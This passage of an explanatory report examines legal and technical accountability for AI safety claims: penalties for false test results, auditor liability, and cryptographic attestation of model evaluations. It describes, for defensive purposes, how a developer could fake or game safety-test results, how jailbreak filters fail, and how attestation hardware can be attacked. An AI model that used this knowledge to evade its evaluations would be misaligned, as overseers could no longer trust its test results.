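| Why the developer reported 97 | California and Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| An executive changed 60 to 97 | Violation | Violation |
| Someone copied the wrong number and nobody checked it | Probably a violation, because the mistake was honest but careless | No violation |
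| The scoring software had a fault that careful testers could not have found | Exempt | No violation |

The exemption makes sense for risk estimates, which are often wrong even when experts make them carefully. Without it, developers would have a strong reason to publish nothing more precise than "we have appropriate safeguards". The states' wording is better than the bill's for the copying mistake, because a state could use the developer's records to show that nobody had checked the figure. Proving what someone knew is harder, and prosecutors failed to convince juries of it in the cases of Scrushy at HealthSouth and Forkner at Boeing.

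The federal ban is narrower in another way: it applies only to the reports that developers publish with new models, while the state bans would also cover a blog post. If the federal bill passed as written, it would probably stop the states from enforcing their bans, because it overrides state laws that impose new transparency obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk. States could still use general laws against fraud and deceptive advertising.

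The maximum fines vary much more than the bans do.

| Law | Maximum fine for the developer | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | New York's attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Illinois's attorney general |
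| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day | The US attorney general, or a state's if it opts in |
| EU AI Act, misleading information given to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, breaches by makers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The European Commission |

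The three states define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of that, or less than one day's revenue. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the same fine is 0.005%, while a 3% fine in the EU would be $600 million.

Earlier versions of the California and New York legislation set higher penalties. California's legislators cut the maximum from $10 million late in the process, when they also added the good-faith exemption, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that New York's original law set penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York Law Journal (2025) called the reduced penalties "modest" and reported that the governor had pressed for the cuts.

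If reporting 97 instead of 60 let the developer release M a month early and earn an extra $40 million, a $1 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. The states are relying on the developer to fear something else more, such as losing customers or being sued by investors. Both states also ban false statements by smaller frontier developers, but Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) shows that SB 53's fines apply only to large ones, and Illinois has the same limit.

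The daily penalty in the FRONTIER Act could be far more serious, since a false report that stayed online for a year might cost the developer $365 million. But the bill leaves unclear whether a false statement "continues" until the developer corrects it. If a court counted only the day of publication, the maximum would be $1 million. The bill's heaviest penalties are for disobeying an emergency order to restrict a model. Violators face a penalty of $10 million a day, and wilful violators face up to ten years in prison.

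### What an auditor can lose

The penalties in the Illinois law apply to developers, so a lead auditor who falsely certified the 97 would face none under it. In California, the state could remove the auditor from its registry and refer the case to the attorney general, according to CalMatters. If the auditor were a licensed accountant, the state's accountancy board would have to investigate. Removal would put a firm that did only covered audits out of business, while a large accounting firm would lose just one line of business.

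An IVO could also lose its state designation. The California agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and CalMatters reports that these must consider factors including material misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor documentation. Under the EU's tougher rules, a notified body can lose its designation and be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover.

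The FRONTIER Act sets no fine for a false report by either kind of assessor, and no sanction of any kind for the annual compliance auditor. An IVO must not knowingly misrepresent or omit anything material, and the Commerce Department would have to revoke its licence if it did. The lead partner must also certify that each report is accurate and omits nothing material, without the qualifier "to the best of my knowledge" that protected signers of the federal software form.

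The bill's most unusual rule requires the department to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO verified turns out not to have "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", even if the IVO made an honest mistake. The IVO can keep its licence only by showing that it reported the flaw and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure happened because the developer did not carry out the remedy.

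Suppose the department finds that M was inadequately protected for part of the year:

| What happened | Does the IVO keep its licence? |
|---|---|
| The IVO reported that the filter failed in Finnish and recommended a fix that would have worked; the developer ignored it | Yes |
| The developer made the recommended fix in full, and it didn't work | No |
| The IVO did careful work, but a month later attackers invented a method that nobody had foreseen | No |
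| The IVO discovered the new method itself and reported it within days; the developer fixed the filter at once | Apparently not |

The last result is perverse because the bill, read literally, treats the IVO better if the developer does nothing. The IVO met the first two conditions, but the developer made the repair promptly, so the failure was not due to ignoring the advice. Officials would probably look for a way around this, such as deciding that the IVO had never "verified" a model whose faults it reported, but correcting the text would be safer.

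The rule also depends on the bill's definition of acceptable risk. In the earlier example, M passed with an expected loss of 100 lives against 1,000 saved. If the IVO missed a flaw that raised the chance of the attack fivefold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, the expected loss would rise to 500 lives, but M would still pass and the IVO would face no penalty under this rule. At 1 in 500, the expected loss would be 2,000 lives, so M would fail and the IVO would lose its licence.

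Revoking licences for honest mistakes would give independent verification organisations (IVOs) a reason to test thoroughly, and the department would not have to prove carelessness. But an IVO could protect itself by listing 200 possible weaknesses with a remedy for each, making the two that matter hard to find. And if only a few IVOs existed, officials would hesitate to declare M inadequately protected, since that finding could leave several developers without a verifier. Suspensions and fines for careless work would be easier to use, with automatic revocation only for dishonesty.

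### When an auditor owes something to strangers

An auditor's client can sue the auditor for breach of contract. A hospital that bought M after reading the audit has no contract with the auditor, and courts have long been wary of claims by third parties who relied on an audit.

The leading American case is *Ultramares v. Touche*, decided by New York's highest court in 1931. Touche, an accounting firm, certified a balance sheet showing that a rubber importer was worth about $1 million when it was insolvent. The firm gave the importer 32 signed copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on one of the copies when it lent the importer money, and it lost the money.

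Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the negligence claim because he feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he ordered a new trial on fraud, because accountants who certify something as fact with no real basis for believing it may be committing fraud. An auditor who signed for the 97 without opening the test log could face a fraud claim on the same reasoning.

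Many American courts now follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of tort law. Under it, someone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business can owe compensation to a limited group whom they intend to guide, or whom they know their client intends to guide. The loss must come from relying on the information in the kind of transaction the supplier had in mind. New York has stayed closer to *Ultramares* and requires conduct that links the auditor to the particular person who relied on the report.

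In Britain, the House of Lords reached a similarly narrow result in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in the electronics company Fidelity and then taken it over, relying on audited accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million. Caparo alleged that the accounts should have shown a loss of more than £400,000. The judges held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, because the law required the audit to help shareholders supervise the company's managers, not to help investors decide what to buy.

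If the developer told its auditor that the report was meant to persuade one named hospital to buy M, that hospital would have a good case under section 552 and a reasonable one under *Caparo*. A hospital that found the report on the developer's website would have a much weaker case. Illinois requires publication, so auditors there know that strangers will read their reports, but a court could decide that the reports' purpose is to inform the state and the public about catastrophic risk, not to guide purchases.

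Section 552 also has a broader rule under which people with a public duty to supply information can owe compensation to anyone the duty was meant to protect. Whether an Illinois auditor has such a duty is untested. The Illinois law creates no private right to sue, a provision legislators added by amendment (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). But the Illinois General Assembly preserved rights and remedies under existing law, so claims for negligence or fraud remain possible.

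The cases above concern lost money, but courts have been more willing to hold certifiers responsible for physical injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), an English court held that an inspector who passed a light aircraft as airworthy owed a duty of care to a passenger, who had not relied on any certificate. French courts made TÜV compensate women who had received PIP implants. Someone injured in an attack that M assisted would rely on cases like these, but would still have to show that a careful audit would have prevented the injury.

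The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would block most such claims against IVOs. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The injured person would need clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that lost only money could not sue, even if the IVO had lied. The bill does not give this protection to the compliance auditor, whose job is much narrower.

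Some immunity is defensible, because one catastrophe could cost more than any assessor owns or could insure, and without a limit on liability few competent firms might apply for a licence. But total immunity for carelessness is more than is needed to solve that problem. A cap on damages, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would keep the risk affordable and give insurers a reason to check the IVO's work.

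### What a certificate does for the developer in court

A certificate can also protect the developer. Legislators revising California's SB 813 greatly changed how the bill treated a developer sued by someone M had injured, when a state-approved private body had certified or audited M before the injury.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in the lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Original text | The certificate is a defence to liability |
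| Revised text | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, and the injured person must prove otherwise |
| Law signed in September 2026 | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

Supporters of legal protection want to reward developers for submitting to voluntary checks. They also have a reasonable fairness argument, since a developer that did everything a competent verifier asked has a stronger claim to have been careful than one that hired no verifier. Jurors who aren't experts may also judge safeguards too harshly once they know the safeguards failed.

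However, protection makes a certificate more valuable even if the verifier's work is poor. In the earlier signalling example, raising the benefit of signing from 10 to 25 made unsafe developers sign too. A presumption of care would also put the burden of proof on the injured person, who has far less access to M's test logs than the developer does. A certificate based on tests from March is poor evidence of care if the developer learned of a new attack in May and did nothing.

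In American law, a medical device maker's protection from injury claims depends on how thoroughly the FDA reviewed the device. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, blocks many such claims under state law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused the same protection for a device cleared through 510(k), because the FDA had only compared the device with an older product. AI assessments are currently closer to 510(k) clearance, so California was right to drop the presumption. A stronger defence might become reasonable for particular claims about M once verifiers can test them thoroughly.

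The final wording makes the fact that an audit took place relevant, whether the result was good or bad. A report listing ten weaknesses that the developer never fixed would be strong evidence for the injured person, so some developers may decide not to commission a voluntary audit, or may narrow its scope to avoid bad findings. Compulsory audits, as in Illinois, leave them less room to do this.

### Whether a company or a person should answer

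If the developer is fined, its owners ultimately pay, and the executive who approved the false statement may lose nothing. Holding executives personally responsible is meant to change that. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act tried this with criminal penalties for executives, but prosecutors have rarely used them for a false signature alone.

Professional licensing is a more promising model. American states license engineers, who put a personal seal on the plans for structures such as bridges and public buildings. In July 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. A change to the hanging rods had doubled the load on a critical connection, and nobody had calculated whether the connection could bear it. Missouri revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer.

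Neither man was convicted of a crime. The licensing board needed to prove only gross negligence, which is much easier than proving that someone knew a statement was false. Companies can often reimburse an executive's fine or buy insurance against it, but they cannot restore a licence.

British banking regulation applies a similar idea to executives. Senior managers have written responsibilities, and regulators can penalise those who fail to take reasonable steps. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that wasn't ready, and many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620, partly because he hadn't done enough to check the supplier's confirmation that it was ready.

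But the regulators did not fine TSB's chief executive, and a developer could similarly choose a signer with little power. If the head of testing must sign for M while the chief executive sets the release date and the testing budget, the person who takes the blame will not have made the important decisions.

Personal risk can also make capable people refuse the job. In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, partly over a statement about security practices on the company's website. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let the claim about that statement proceed, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. Security chiefs had warned that such cases would discourage people from taking these posts. Those who do sign may become too cautious, because they are held responsible for a wrong approval and get little credit for a correct one. A nervous signer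 might delay an update that repairs M's filter.

For M, it would make sense to divide the responsibility. The head of testing could sign for facts within their own knowledge, such as the 97, and lose the right to sign if they were grossly careless. The chief executive would sign for the decision to release M and describe the evidence they had read, as SB 1047 would have required of a senior officer. The company would pay any compensation. Licensing the head of testing as an engineer would be premature because, although a board could recognise a failure to read the log, it could not judge competence without agreed methods for testing frontier models.

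Signers also need to be able to refuse to sign. Illinois forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. The head of testing could therefore tell the attorney general that the company was about to publish a false figure of 97. But the protection covers reporting, so someone who declined to sign and told nobody might have to rely on ordinary employment law.

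## Cryptographic attestation: statements signed by machines

If someone at M's developer changes a test result from 60 blocked attempts to 97, outsiders may never find out unless a colleague reports it. A computer can make this falsification much harder by recording which test ran on which model and signing the record, so that any later change can be detected. Programmers have protected ordinary software this way for decades. The methods for large AI models are newer, and their costs fell sharply in 2026.

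### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one of M's weights unpredictably changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The developer can therefore publish M's hash without revealing any weights, and anyone who later obtains a file can hash it to check whether it is the same one.

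A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines the private key with a document's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document, but nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a matching signature. The check fails if even one character of the document changes.

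Readers also need to know whose public key they have. Usually another organisation signs a statement linking the key to its owner, a third vouches for the second, and so on until the chain reaches someone the reader already trusts. Accreditation works in much the same way.

The security of a signature depends on the mathematics behind it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using an AI model significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no system in production. But a record that has to last ten years, such as an EU declaration of conformity, may need to be signed again with a newer scheme in that time.

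### An attestation for M, step by step

With these two tools, a signed record of M's test could work as follows:

1. The developer publishes the hash of M 1.0's weights.
2. The auditor publishes the hash of the list of 100 attempts and the hash of the test program, which sends the attempts to M, scores the replies and fixes settings such as the filter. The list itself can stay secret.
3. A computer loads the weights, the list and the program, hashes each of them and runs the test. M blocks 97 attempts.
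4. The computer signs a record containing the three hashes, the result and a random number that the verifier chose for this run.
5. The verifier checks the signature, compares the hashes with the published ones and confirms the random number.

| What a dishonest developer might do | What the verifier notices |
|---|---|
| Test a safer model in place of M | The weights' hash is wrong |
| Drop the ten hardest attempts | The list's hash is wrong |
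| Loosen the scoring or strengthen the filter for the test | The program's hash is wrong |
| Change 60 to 97 in the signed record | The signature doesn't fit |
| Present last month's record again | The random number is wrong |
| Run the test 20 times and publish the best result | Nothing |
| Type a false result into a new record and sign it | Nothing |

The last row is the most serious. If the developer holds the private key, the signature proves only that the developer made the claim, as an executive's signature would. Either the key has to be stored where the developer can't access it, or the verifier needs proof of the computation itself.

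### Signed models and build records

In the SolarWinds attack, hackers inserted malicious code while the company was building an update, so the update went out with a valid SolarWinds signature. The attack showed software companies that signing the finished product isn't enough, and several projects now record how software was made as well as who released it.

In in-toto, an open framework, a project's owner signs a plan that lists each step of production and who may carry it out. Whoever performs a step signs a record containing the hashes of its inputs and outputs. A verifier can then check that the output of one step is the input of the next. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades such records. Its first build level requires only that the record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate each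 build and keep the signing key away from the people whose software it is building, which M's test result also needs.

Sigstore spares developers from guarding private keys for years. It issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes and links a new key to an email account or an automated process, then records the signature in a public log. Developers could search the log for files that someone else signed in their name.

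In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that also hosts SLSA, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing AI models. A large model consists of many files, so the tool lists the hash of each one and signs the list. A hospital that downloaded M could confirm that nobody had swapped a file on the way.

Most hospitals would instead send their questions to the developer's servers, and a signed file in storage doesn't show which model answers them. Model cards, in which developers describe a model's training and test results, have the same limitation. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

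### Chips that sign

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. In principle, even the machine's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. When a program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement. The program can then request a signed document containing the measurement and any data the program supplies, such as M's result and the hashes of the weights and the list. The private signing key stays in the platform, and its certificate chain leads back to the company behind the technology, such as Intel or Amazon's AWS.

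In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used an AWS enclave to prove that a safety filter had checked an AI agent's replies. In their tests, verification caught all 10 attempts to run altered filter code, all 100 altered attestations and all 100 altered replies. The enclave made responses about a third slower.

In a test by Jin and colleagues, the filter recognised only 54% of unsafe content, so a user could receive a dangerous reply with a valid proof that the filter had run. The check also requires the filter's code to be public, which lets a malicious developer practise getting past it. The researchers warn against advertising such a proof as a proof of safety.

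A verifier still has to trust the company whose key signs the attestation, the design of the hardware, and whoever read the test program. If the program is written to report 97 whatever happens, the hardware will still sign that result. The hardware also has a poor security record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a count by Intel of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind.

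Attestation is even less secure against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract Intel's attestation keys from a server and forge signatures. If M's developer owned the server, it would have the physical access needed for such an attack, so an auditor would do better to insist on a data centre that someone else runs.

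### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for running safety tests without revealing the model's weights to the auditor or the test questions to the developer, who could otherwise train the model on them. Both parties first check that a genuine enclave is running the agreed software. The developer then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and publishes the signed result in a public log. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has tried something similar with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology.

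Schnabl and colleagues ran the prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with a small model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (attempts to provoke toxic replies). They then repeated the tests without an enclave, on ordinary processors and on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

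| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No enclave, GPU | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The paper's own prices imply that inference in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as on a GPU. The paper reports 21.7 times, which is roughly the ratio for ordinary processors without an enclave. Moving from a GPU to ordinary processors multiplied the cost by about 22, and adding the enclave multiplied it by another 2.2. Most of that second increase came from having to rent a larger machine, since the enclave slowed the same four cores by only about 10%.

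Newer GPUs can work inside the protected environment themselves. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight of them, with the protection on and off. The protection slowed running models by 1% to 3% when the software was configured well and by 30% to 40% when it wasn't. It slowed training by 10% to 13%. They assumed the protection was secure and measured only its effect on performance. For a model that fits on one server, though, the slowdown is no longer much of an objection to testing inside an enclave.

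The prototype also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The enclave can sign a statement that the compressed version came from the original, but not that the two behave alike, and the accuracy figures suggest that they differ slightly. Quoting the 2.4% as a finding about the full model would be what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which ties the developer to those weights as a hash would. The developer then turns every step of the model's computation into equations and proves that they all hold, without revealing the weights.

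The verifier can check a proof without repeating the computation. One widely used method, the sumcheck protocol, checks a sum of about a million terms in 20 short rounds. In each round the prover must answer a random challenge consistently with its earlier answers, and a prover that began with a false total will almost certainly fail. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, while producing one is the bottleneck, partly because AI chips are built for a different kind of arithmetic.

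*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed bundling such proofs into a signed evaluation, so that outsiders could confirm a secret model's score on a public test. At the time this was practical only for fairly small models. Two systems from November 2026 have changed that. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one, and the other is FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from two universities and the company StarkWare.

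| System | Largest model | Speed on one GPU | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens in 13 minutes | Under 200 kB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | About 110 tokens a second | 19 MB per 1,024 tokens | Yes |

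The GPUs differ, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times the GPU time of running the model normally. Few companies would accept that on every customer's question, but a test is a much smaller workload. If M resembled FlashProve's test model and each of the 3,000 attempts in the larger test fitted into 1,024 tokens, one GPU could prove all of them in under eight hours. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proving 3,000 attempts of that length would cost about $190. Sable's proofs gradually leak information about the weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for auditors of models whose weights are already public.

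The proofs cover a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas companies normally serve versions that use rounded decimals. The small differences between the two add up. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's preferred token at every position. Solberg found that Sable's version of one model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Unless the developer served customers the whole-number version, the proof would cover a closely related model rather than the one they use.

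FlashProve also handles only short exchanges and models of one design, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). A proof that M gave a certain reply doesn't show whether the reply was harmful, so the developer would have to prove the scoring as well or show the replies to the auditor. Someone also has to check the proof software. FlashProve's team proved the protocol's security with a computer proof checker, but Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code agree in every detail.

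Proofs about training take far longer to produce. Xia and colleagues report that for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a single fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A developer who wanted to prove that a model was never trained on a forbidden data set would need a faster method.

### Certificates for international agreements

Baker and colleagues consider a harder case, in which rival governments agree to limit AI but each suspects the other of cheating. They suggest that AI chips could sign "workload certificates" for what they run. A certificate could confirm that a model came from particular code and data, that it produced a particular text, or that a safety test gave a particular result.

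The company would declare where in the chips' memory the weights and data are. System software that the company can't replace would check the declaration and sign the certificate. To stop the company from hiding embarrassing certificates, each chip could keep a permanent count of those it has issued. The count would also expose a developer that tested M 20 times and published only the best result. Inspectors could also add up the computing time that the certificates cover. If a company's 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month and its certificates account for 6 million, it would have to explain the other 1.2 million.

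Much of this doesn't exist yet. No existing software can reliably recognise weights that a company has disguised as something else. Governments would also need chip designs that outside experts have vetted, and a way to confirm that the chips in a data centre match those designs, since neither the United States nor China would simply trust the other's suppliers. Baker and colleagues think that current chips are probably too easy to hack and that fixing this could mean replacing millions of them.

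*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also concludes that the approach needs more research. One reason it gives is that protected computing worked on only one GPU at a time. The eight-GPU tests show that this limit no longer holds, but training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs. For the near term, Baker and colleagues see more promise in whistleblowers and staff interviews, which need no new technology.

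### What the auditor still has to sign

If the cryptography and the hardware both work perfectly, the signature proves that this test program ran on these weights with this list, and that the result was 97. It doesn't prove that the list was a good test of M's safeguards, or that customers get the system that was tested. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes the same limit for software that scores research proposals, where attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

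Engineers can partly verify that the deployed system is the one that was tested. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, a second enclave loads a model only if its hash matches that of the audited model, and it signs each reply together with the prompt and the audit result. A hospital could then confirm that the audited weights produced the reply it received. But M's filter and tools might run outside the enclave, where nothing measures them, and the hospital would learn nothing about the versions of M that the developer's own staff use.

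For an auditor working under the Illinois law, a signed record would settle some questions and leave others untouched.

| Question in the audit | What a signed record can settle | What the auditor has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Did M 1.2 block at least 95 attempts? | The count, the version and the list | Whether the program scored the replies correctly |
| Did the developer release only versions that passed? | Whether the released weights match tested ones | Whether a new filter or tool called for another test |
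| Are the internal controls adequate? | Whether required tests ran | Whether staff could object to a release without fear |
| Did the developer substantially comply? | Nothing directly | Whether a deviation was material |

The auditor would choose the attempts, read the test program and supply the random number, then cite the record's hash in the signed report. This would make the auditor's work easier to check, since a state inspector could verify the record years later without seeing M's weights. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave also publishes its key before anyone loads a file, so any test that was started but whose result was never reported would leave a trace in the log. MORSECORP's customer had no such trace when MORSECORP withheld its consultant's score.

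An auditor with full access to M may not need any of this, because rerunning the 100 attempts takes less computation than proving them and also lets the auditor try new ones. The signed record is most useful to people without access, such as the hospital or a state that receives only a redacted report.

If the program counts a harmful reply in Finnish as a refusal, the signature on the result is still valid, so the auditor who approved the program remains responsible for the error.
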